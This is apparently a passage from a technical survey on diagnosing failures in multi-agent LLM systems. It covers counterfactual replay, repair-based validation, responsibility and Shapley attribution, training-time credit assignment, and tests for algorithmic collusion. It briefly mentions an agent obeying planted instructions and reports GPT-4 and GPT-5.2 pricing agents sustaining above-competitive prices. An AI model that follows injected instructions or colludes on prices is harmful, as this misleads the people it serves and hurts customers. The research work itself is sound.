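A replay is informative only if the restored run matches the original apart from the deliberate change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original continuation. Nine of the 24 continuations differed from the original when the tool failure rate was 5%, and 20 differed when it was 20%. The saved and restored states were identical byte for byte,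 but the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the snapshots included that position, all 24 continuations matched.

Two obvious checks would have missed the problem. Five restored copies of each state matched one another every time, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final results also matched, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. To catch the problem, the evaluator has to compare a restored run with the original run, or with a fresh run that repeats all the earlier steps.

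Even a perfect snapshot can't guarantee that a hosted model will give the same reply again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model on another company's servers, and none of four replies came back the same. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its replies. Shah attributes such variation to rounding errors and to providers processing several users' requests together.

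An evaluator who only wants to compare failure rates needs unedited continuations from the restored state to fail about as often as the live system would have from that point, but the replies don't have to be identical. These continuations serve as the control group for each edit. However, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay method with a reported, measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs.

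Replaying is harder with real tools, since repeating the payment step 20 times could send 20 refunds. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools, and the method doesn't cover tools with real side effects. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that the text of a log isn't enough to reconstruct hidden state or outside services that have since changed. For example, the published Who&When logs contain only messages, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step.

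Replay also takes a lot of computing. Testing every step of a 30-step run with 20 continuations each requires 600 partial runs. Since later steps leave less to re-run, this is equivalent to about 310 complete runs if every step takes the same amount of computing. Having a judge read the log and pick three steps to test reduces this to 60 partial runs, but replay then can't identify a step that caused the failure if the judge didn't pick it.

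### What a successful repair shows

Ma and colleagues test a diagnosis by trying to repair the failure. Their method, DoVer, splits a run into attempts, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out. In each attempt, a language model identifies a suspected mistake and edits the orchestrator's plan or one of its instructions to correct it. The system then continues from the edit three times. The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two continuations succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two continuations but made little or no extra progress.

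| Tasks | Edits tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the WebSurfer agent hadn't found a data file. The edit told WebSurfer to open the file, and it did, but the run still failed. WebSurfer had already opened the file in the original run. Even an inconclusive test can expose a missing capability. In one such case, the edit told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three of the inconclusive cases.

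A validated diagnosis may still be wrong, for example because the edited runs succeeded by chance. If unedited continuations would succeed 20% of the time, an edit with no effect will still produce at least two successes in three runs about 10% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that another method, REFLECT, guards against this kind of error with placebo edits and edits at the wrong step. If these work as often as the proposed repair, the repair's success is weak evidence about the cause.

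Another reason is that many different repairs may work. In one of CausalFlow's tests on arithmetic problems, Bonagiri and colleagues generated five corrections for each of 825 steps. For 615 of those steps, at least two corrections led to a right answer, according to the model that judged them. Either correcting most steps really could have saved the run or the judge was too lenient. In both cases, a successful repair does little to narrow down the cause. A run can also be repaired without diagnosing a particular step. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that critiques and rewrites the whole answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow.

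A change can also prevent a failure without fixing its cause. In one of Sharma's simulated payment cases, a customer's payment went through, but the confirmation message was lost and another message arrived out of order. The agent never learned of the payment, and the merchant lost $28. Restoring either message would have prevented the loss. Forcing the agent to ship the goods immediately would also have prevented it, but at that point the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid. Blaming the agent's decision would misattribute an infrastructure fault to the agent.

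Sharma planted 365 such infrastructure failures, and a method that could change only the agent's actions attributed all of them to the agent. This was inevitable because the method could not identify a lost message as the cause. The experiment used simple programmed agents instead of language models, but the limitation applies to any replay that changes only what agents do.

An unsuccessful repair doesn't rule out a suspected fault either. In 70 of Sharma's cases, two faults were each enough to cause the loss, so repairing only one made no difference. The solution is to search for the smallest set of repairs that together prevent the loss. This search identified the planted faults every time and took an average of 2.3 replays per case, though exact replay made it much easier than it would be with language models.

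A diagnosis can also be tested on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method that changes a task's setting or practical demands, keeps the question and required outcome, and checks whether the same error returns. If the decision agent also obeys planted instructions in messages about deliveries and passwords, its weakness extends beyond the original refund case.

Re-running on new tasks may still not show which agent to blame when two contribute to the same failure, like the coder and reviewer who both misread a date format. Correcting either one will also prevent the failure on similar tasks, so an evaluator who stops after the first successful repair will blame whichever agent they corrected first.

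## Dividing responsibility among several agents

When a failure has more than one source, correcting one agent at a time can misleadingly overstate or understate each agent's responsibility. In the example of the coder and reviewer who both misread a date format, correcting either agent prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. If two agents each send a command to delete the same customer database, correcting one changes nothing because the other's command still deletes it, so neither looks responsible.

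| | Failure needs both errors | Either error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only the first agent | Run succeeds | Run fails |
| Correct only the second agent | Run succeeds | Run fails |
| Correct both | Run succeeds | Run succeeds |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 200% of the failure | 0% of the failure |

Teams made of copies often have redundant agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has a clone. Removing any one agent then has no effect, so a method that scores each agent by the effect of removing it gives every agent zero.

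### Causes that one change doesn't reveal

The traditional legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for the action. It finds no cause at all for the deleted database. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual causation* that handles such cases. In simplified form, an action is a cause of an outcome if:

1. the action and the outcome both happened;
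2. there is a contingency, meaning a change to some other facts, under which changing the action would change the outcome, although the contingency alone would not;
3. the action includes nothing superfluous.

Each deletion command now counts as a cause, because the deletion would depend on it if the other agent had sent nothing.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no judgment of whether an action caused an outcome with a number. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. The action's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), or zero if it isn't a cause. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, anyone who voted for the winner could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters have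 to switch before one vote matters, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

By the same rule, the coder and the reviewer each have a degree of 1, and the agents that deleted the database each have 1/2. A degree measures how close an agent or voter came to being decisive, and Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that this is roughly how people assign responsibility. The degrees are not shares, since they don't have to add up to 1. Those of the winning voters add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the unanimous one.

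The answer also depends on how much detail the evaluator includes. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree drops to 0. Suzy's rises to 1 if the evaluator may consider the possibility that Billy throws and misses, and stays at 1/2 otherwise. The same applies to the two deletion commands. If the model includes exact timestamps, the agent whose command arrived second didn't cause the deletion, even though it behaved just as badly and needs fixing just as much.

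"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" defines an agent's *degree of blame* as its average degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has a live bullet and no one knows which, the marksman who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If two agents sent commands to delete the same data and each thought it was acting alone, both have a degree of blame of 1, whichever command arrived first.

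### Agents that adapt to one another

Unlike voters, who choose at the same time, agents in a team usually act in turn and respond to what they have seen. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) model this case in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Each agent in their model sees only part of the situation and acts on its *information state*, which is everything it uses to decide.

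They show that both earlier definitions can give odd answers here. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the poison had stayed there. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

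The but-for test can also wrongly count doing nothing as part of a cause. An assassin has two chances to poison the water and will do so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second. Saving the victim requires changing both actions, since the assassin would otherwise use the second chance, so the test counts both as part of the cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a minimal set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if its agent would have been in the same information state in the run with those changes; otherwise it is part of the contingency. The first poisoning is therefore the cause, and doing nothing afterwards is not.

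Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that, under Chockler and Halpern's rule, an agent can reduce its degree of responsibility by behaving worse. An assassin who would have made only one attempt has a degree of 1, while one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because two actions have to change to prevent the killing. A payment agent that retries every blocked refund would lower its degree in the same way. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of the count, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

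One test of the definitions used a card game between two teams of two, in which players bid cards for prizes. Even a simple five-round game that ended in a draw had 19 different explanations, each a minimal set of changes that would have made the team under study win. One of the team's players bore most of the responsibility when only the distinct causes were counted, but the other did when the alternative moves and contingencies were counted too. In most games where the team took 12 actions, Halpern and Pearl's definition misclassified at least two of those actions, and the but-for test misclassified at least three. When such errors were corrected, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

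The researchers knew every random event and the simple rules the players followed. Language-model agents are harder to analyse. If all the agents read one shared chat, changing an early message changes the context of every later agent. Under a literal reading of the new definition, no later agent would then be in the same information state. So when either of two errors would be enough to cause the failure, all the responsibility would fall on whichever agent acted first. An evaluator would have to decide which differences in context matter to an agent's decision.

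### Shares that add up

Shapley values add up to the size of the failure, unlike degrees of responsibility. In the invented two-agent table from the first section, a pair of reference agents fails in 5% of runs. Replacing one reference agent with A raises the failure rate by 2 percentage points, replacing the other with B raises it by 3, and replacing both raises it by 35.

To find the shares, bring in the agents one at a time. If A comes first, A adds 2 points and B then adds 33. If B comes first, B adds 3 and A then adds 32. Averaging over the two orders gives

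A: (2 + 32) / 2 = 17 points

B: (33 + 3) / 2 = 18 points,

which add up to 35. For n agents, let v(S) be the rise in the failure rate when the agents in group S are in place and reference agents fill the other positions. Agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

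The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total among agents that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, an agent that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two effects are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares of the two effects. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar measure to systems in which outcomes depend on chance.

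These properties also show where 17 and 18 come from. Of the 35 points, 2 appear whenever A is present, 3 appear whenever B is present, and 30 appear only when both are. A gets all of the first 2, and B gets all of the next 3. The two agents are interchangeable in the joint part, so each gets half of the 30, which gives A 2 + 15 = 17 and B 3 + 15 = 18. The equal split follows from the rule, and no measurement shows that A and B each caused 15 of those points.

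Shapley values use information that the degree of responsibility leaves out. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) gives an example in which player 3 could bring about the outcome with either player 1 or player 2. All three players have a degree of 1/2 because each belongs to a responsible pair, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. If the outcome requires player 3 and at least one of the others, the Shapley values are 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 each for players 1 and 2.

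### The part that belongs to nobody

The shares don't show that 30 of the 35 points are joint. The table compares the pair with another invented pair whose effects are additive.

| | A and B | Another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 2 and 3 points | 17 and 18 points |
| Joint effect | 30 points | 0 points |
| Shapley values | 17 and 18 points | 17 and 18 points |
| Failure rate after replacing the first agent | 8% | 23% |
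| Failure rate after replacing the second agent | 7% | 22% |

Replacing either A or B nearly solves the problem for that pair, but the other pair needs both agents replaced. A developer who sees only the shares would expect the same repair to work equally well for both pairs.

The two cases at the start of this section are even harder to tell apart, because the coder and the reviewer each get half of the failure, and so do the two agents that deleted the database. An interaction index distinguishes the cases by reporting the joint effect alongside the shares. For two agents, the index is the interaction contrast from the first section, which is 30 points for A and B, +1 for the coder and the reviewer, and −1 for the deleted database. A positive value means the errors do more damage together than separately, while a negative value means their effects overlap.

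In larger teams, the Shapley interaction index of agents i and j averages this contrast over every group S of other agents that might already be in place:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

The index can still mislead if a failure needs three agents, because it is then 0.5 for each of the three pairs, although no pair can cause the failure without the remaining agent. Another measure, the Harsanyi dividend, gives each group only the part of the effect that its smaller subgroups don't account for, so the group of three gets 1 and every other group gets 0. But ten agents have 1,013 groups of two or more, and a list that long is little help to a developer. It is probably best to report the separate effects and the largest pair interactions, and to add a dividend for a larger group only if there is a specific reason to suspect it.

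*MACIE* (2025) also looks for interactions in a separate step. It first estimates each agent's effect as though agents could be judged independently. Strong interactions can make those estimates unfair, so it offers Shapley values as an option.

### Checking the shares against a known answer

Shah tested a Shapley estimator on a synthetic run whose outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Here, leaving a step out of a group means letting the agent take it again, as in the replay method from the last section. The true total effect was 0.91, which implies that a retaken step goes wrong 30% of the time. When both steps are retaken, the run fails with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

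Each step's exact share is its average effect over the two possible orders. Keeping one bad step raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.30, and keeping the other as well raises it to 1, so each step gets (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third step that had no influence, and the estimates added up to 0.909. On the same run, the effects of redrawing one step at a time added up to more than the true total of 0.91.

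Like Shah's other synthetic tests, this one checks the calculation and not its use on real conversations.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also do harm through the way other agents respond to it. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated an AI system that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override them. In one failed case, overriding the AI at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. About 37 of those 82 percentage points came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and about 45 from the override's direct effect on the patient's condition.

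The researchers used Shapley values to divide the 37 points between the AI and the clinician. To calculate these values, they let the agents in a group respond to the changed treatment while any others repeated what they did in the original run. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the two agents' separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley values always added up to the combined effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving the clinician 73.5% of the blame for that decision, instead of all of it, if nobody could expect the clinician to predict the AI's responses.

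However, their method can hide the influence of an agent that manages others. In another experiment, a language model planned deliveries for two agents that moved around a grid. When the researchers made one of them pick up a different object, the planner changed its instructions. The method still attributed the whole effect to the moving agent and none to the planner, because the planner couldn't act on the grid itself. An orchestrator that only sends messages could look blameless for the same reason.

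### Credit in training

Researchers who train teams by reinforcement learning also need to divide a shared result. If every agent gets the same reward, an agent that did nothing useful learns to repeat what it did. *Difference rewards* compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action:

Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ)).

Here s is the situation, u is the set of all the agents' actions, u⁻ᵃ is the same set without agent a's action, and cᵃ is the default action. The last term doesn't depend on what agent a did, so any action that raises the agent's own score also raises the team's. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) points out two difficulties: each agent needs an extra simulation, and it is often unclear what the default action should be.

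Their method, COMA, replaces the default action with the agent's own average behaviour. A *critic*, a neural network trained alongside the agents, predicts the team's future reward Q for any combination of actions. Agent a's credit is

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′)),

where the sum covers every action u′ the agent could have taken, and πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) is its probability of taking that action given what it has seen. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a difference reward computed from a learned critic.

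Suppose an agent approves a refund 70% of the time and refuses it 30%, and the critic predicts a reward of 0.2 for approving and 0.9 for refusing. The baseline is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. Approving gets a credit of 0.2 − 0.41 = −0.21, and refusing gets 0.9 − 0.41 = +0.49, so training makes refusal more likely. In battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than other methods that trained agents with critics.

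A language-model agent's action is a whole message, so there are too many alternatives to list. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, a method that samples some of them. C3 restores the run to just before a message and has the same agent write several versions of it. The rest of the team then finishes the run several times from each version. A version's credit is its average result minus the average for the other versions. If four versions have success rates of 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50, the best one gets 0.75 − 0.417 = 0.33.

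Running the alternatives was much more accurate than predicting their results. In a two-agent team solving mathematics problems, C3 with four continuations per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), C3 was the only method in its collection that used counterfactuals to give credit to individual messages.

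Training with C3 raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same score. Messages in that test could have at most 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained team scored 88.5% and C3 raised this to 89.5%. Much of the gain under the 512-token limit may therefore have come from learning to fit a solution into a short message.

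C3 is less reliable for early messages in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. The opening message has less influence on the final answer in a long chain, so random variation hides its effect. Based on their variance figures, the ten-agent chain would need roughly 200 continuations per alternative, instead of four, to match the two-agent reliability.

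### Why a good training signal can be an unfair diagnosis

Training an agent requires knowing which of its actions to make more likely, while diagnosing a failure requires comparing agents with one another. COMA and C3 measure whether a message was better or worse than what the same agent usually writes. An agent that approves every fraudulent refund therefore gets a credit of zero, just as it looks harmless when a replay resamples its decision. This works as a training signal, since the agent never produces a better action to reinforce, but using it as a diagnosis would clear the worst agent in the team.

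The size of the credit is also partly arbitrary. Subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the expected direction of training unchanged, and a good baseline only reduces noise. Giving every agent the full team reward is therefore a valid training signal, although it doesn't help a developer identify which agent to fix. Different baselines can be equally correct for training and still rank the agents differently, and the credit scores from a training run don't have to add up to the team's result, so a developer shouldn't treat them as shares of responsibility.

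Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use a signal closer to a diagnosis. One model, the Thinker, writes out reasoning, and another, the Solver, gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the Solver's result alone, so the Thinker gets no credit for a correct answer the Solver would have reached alone. On the same 500 mathematics problems, this signal beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points with all four models in the main comparison. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on one set of competition problems, a model scored 45.0% with the new signal and 57.5% with the shared reward.

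The Solver has no corresponding score, because without the Solver there is no answer to mark. The method works well enough for training, but a developer can't use it to tell which of the two models contributed more.

### What takes the absent agent's place

Every method in this section compares an agent with something, and this choice can affect the result more than the formula does.

| What takes the agent's place | What the score measures | What it can miss |
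|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an empty message | The value of having the agent at all | Agents the task can't do without |
| A default action | How far the agent's action differs from the default | Anything that a badly chosen default also gets wrong |
| The same agent, deciding again | Whether this decision was unusual for the agent | Mistakes the agent always makes |
| A reference model | How the agent compares with a realistic replacement | Flaws the reference model shares |

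Removing agents to compute Shapley values is particularly confusing when the aim is to explain failures, because a team with no agents always fails. If the full team fails in 40% of runs, the values must sum to 40 − 100 = −60 percentage points. Together, the agents get credit for preventing failures, but the values don't explain why 40% of runs still fail.

Removing an agent also changes what the others read. Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift an agent's score and that extra runs won't reduce the shift. The shift is the same for every message the agent might have written, so it doesn't affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents. In the 52 most sensitive cases they tested, the shift averaged 0.02 on a scale where success counts as 1, but it was above 0.19 in a quarter of them and below −0.08 in another quarter. Some of that spread is sampling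 noise. Replacing the empty message with a neutral placeholder made no detectable difference.

Some methods compare agents or actions with a fixed baseline instead. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replaces every absent agent with a baseline model. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures how much each action raises the risk above a safe baseline, so an action that never raises it gets a score of zero.

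The choice of reference model can change both the agents' shares of responsibility and the interaction between them. In an invented example, A writes code, B reviews it, and an evaluator compares them with two reference models.

| | Careful reference | Careless reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference writes, reference reviews | 5% fail | 20% fail |
| A writes, reference reviews | 7% fail | 38% fail |
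| Reference writes, B reviews | 8% fail | 22% fail |
| A writes, B reviews | 40% fail | 40% fail |
| A's Shapley value | 17 points | 18 points |
| B's Shapley value | 18 points | 2 points |
| Joint effect | 30 points | 0 points |

The careful reference catches A's mistakes in review, so B looks half responsible for letting them through. The careless reference also misses them, so B looks no worse than normal and nearly all the responsibility falls on A. Both calculations are correct, but the careful reference is the better choice if the developer could use that model as a reviewer, because the results then predict what replacing B with it would achieve. The evaluator should state which reference was used next to the shares.

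### How the cost grows

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires a failure rate for every combination of agents, and each extra agent doubles the number of combinations. The ten-agent example in the second section requires more than 51,000 runs, and twenty agents have more than a million combinations.

Evaluators can sample random orders instead. For each order, they start with the reference team, bring in the tested agents one by one, and record each change in the outcome. With ten agents, 100 orders and one run per team, this takes 1,100 runs. If the outcomes are close to coin tosses, each share has a margin of error of around 14 points. That is precise enough to identify an agent responsible for half the failures, but not to rank agents with similar shares. Shah reruns a combination whenever it comes up in a new order, because reusing the earlier result would make the shares look more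 certain than they are.

Finding actual causes also takes a lot of computation, since the evaluator has to search through sets of actions that could have changed. Triantafyllou and colleagues tried every set of up to four changes in their card game. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces this with a tree search that explores the more promising sets first.

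If joint failures mostly involve two agents, an evaluator can skip the larger groups. For ten agents, testing the reference team, each agent alone among reference agents, and each pair takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 combinations, or 2,800 runs at 50 runs each. The evaluator can then add up the individual and pair effects to predict how often the full team should fail, and run the full team to check. If it fails much more often than predicted, the failures probably involve interactions among at least three agents, and the evaluator should next test larger groups that include the pairs with the strongest interactions.

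## Telling collusion from independent behaviour

The methods in the last section compare what an agent did with something else it could have done. Collusion, in which agents sustain an outcome that benefits them jointly at others' expense, is harder to attribute because each agent's conduct may look acceptable on its own. For example, two competing shops may both charge $6 for a product. The harm to customers comes from the two prices together, and those prices can have several causes. The shops' pricing agents may have agreed on them, or each agent may have learned that the other retaliates against price cuts. Both agents may run on the same model, which produces the same price for both, or both may be bad at setting prices.

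Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, because economists can calculate what competing firms would do there.

### What a colluding firm gives up

Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2.

| Outputs | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
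|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete: 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Both collude: 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Firm 1 deviates: 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.50 |

When both firms produce 4, neither can earn more by changing only its own output. When both produce 3, either could earn 2.25 more by switching to 4.5 while the other stays at 3. A firm that keeps producing 3 gives up that gain every round, so its behaviour needs an explanation.

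Fear of retaliation is one reason for firm 1 to stay at 3. If firm 2 responds to any deviation by producing 4 from then on, firm 1 gains 2.25 once by deviating and loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next round. Staying at 3 pays if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2.25, which requires a δ of about 0.53 or more.

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments like these. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), recent American court decisions go further and require an express agreement, partly because courts struggle to distinguish a firm that is tacitly colluding from one that merely anticipates its rivals' reactions.

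### Algorithms that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing algorithms would learn to collude without instructions to do so. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of how valuable action a is in situation s. Here the action was one of 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

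new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in the new situation],

where π is the profit it has just earned and α sets how fast it learns. At first it tries prices at random, and later it mostly picks the one with the highest estimate. The algorithms could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance.

The researchers measured the profit gain, Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ). Here π̄ is a firm's average profit once prices have settled, πᴺ is its profit under competition, and πᴹ is its profit if one monopolist set all the prices. With two firms, Δ was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

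Algorithms that are bad at competing could also earn high profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran versions in which collusion made no sense, because the algorithms either had no memory and so couldn't punish each other, or were set to maximise only the current round's profit. In both versions, most of the extra profit disappeared.

They then ran a forced-deviation test. Once prices had settled, they made one algorithm cut its price for a single round, to the most profitable level for that round, and then let it choose its own prices again. The other algorithm cut its price in response, and in most cases prices took five to seven rounds to recover. The deviation was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms priced even lower in the next round. This further drop is consistent with punishment and hard to explain as prices simply drifting back to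 their usual level.

### High prices without collusion

The main objection is that the algorithms may not have finished learning. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the problem to two prices, high and low, so they could list every possible strategy. About 57% of their 1,000 runs did not end in a collusive equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that punish price cuts and that neither firm would want to change. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so some high prices must have had another cause.

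They also constructed a pair of strategies that can fool the forced-deviation test.

| Prices in the last round | Firm 1 now charges | Firm 2 now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Only firm 1 low | Low | Low |
| Only firm 2 low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If an evaluator forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Firm 1 loses money overall if δ is above 0.27, so this looks like punishment. But firm 2 could cut its price in every round without firm 1 ever responding, and it keeps its price high only because it has missed this opportunity. An evaluator can detect this by forcing each firm to deviate in turn, and should look at individual runs as well as averages.

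Den Boer and colleagues also question whether the original result matters in practice. With the δ of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to the value of its profits, but the algorithms needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle. This is a good reason to doubt that firms would adopt these particular algorithms, though it doesn't affect what the algorithms had learned by the end.

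In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices are "spurious" and show how to produce them. In a market where each unit cost 1, algorithms without memory that explored at random learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest profitable price available. Others began with unrealistically high estimates for every price and tried a new one only when the last had earned less than estimated. These settled on much higher prices, even without memory. Forced deviations led to punishment among patient algorithms that had memory and explored at random, but not in the spurious cases. The test can therefore separate collusion from spurious high prices, although the article answers other critics and doesn't discuss the two-price counterexample.

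*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that the algorithms also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Calvano and colleagues reply that some textbook collusive strategies do the same, but they admit that the behaviour is puzzling. When testing for collusion, it makes sense to force price increases as well as cuts, because an agent that reacts equally badly to both may just be responding to an unfamiliar situation.

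### Language models as pricing agents

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in essentially the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI. The agents couldn't message each other.

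The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices and to total profits near those of a monopoly. Agents with either prompt answered "yes" all 20 times when asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more, so the second prompt's extra information doesn't explain the difference. The wording apparently changed what the agents paid attention to.

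A merchant could therefore unknowingly cause high prices with an innocent instruction. Asking the model wouldn't help much, because ChatGPT's answer to the researchers was that it would not help them collude.

General incompetence at pricing is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs of one test when it was the only seller. But when there were two sellers, agents with the first prompt sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. Prices that high reduce both firms' profits, so poor optimisation probably played some part.

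Fish and colleagues used a form of counterfactual replay to test whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They restored the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid price wars. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up over cost. Inserting a plan to undercut the competitor instead lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes can't explain both effects, because they go in opposite directions. Fear of price wars is therefore a cause of the high prices, though probably not the only one.

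The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker. With the first prompt, an agent's price was about 1 cent lower after a round in which its rival's price was 10 cents lower. With the second prompt, it was about 0.2 cents lower. These figures come from price changes that the agents made themselves, and forcing an agent to deviate would be a better test.

Fish and colleagues call any above-competitive outcome "algorithmic collusion" if algorithms reach it without human design, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their subject in the same way. This definition is useful to a regulator who cares about harm to customers, but it is too broad for attribution because it covers both retaliation and mistakes.

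Newer models still show this tendency. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. Δ, calculated from their reported profits, was about 43%, half of what the Q-learning algorithms reached.

### Dividing a market

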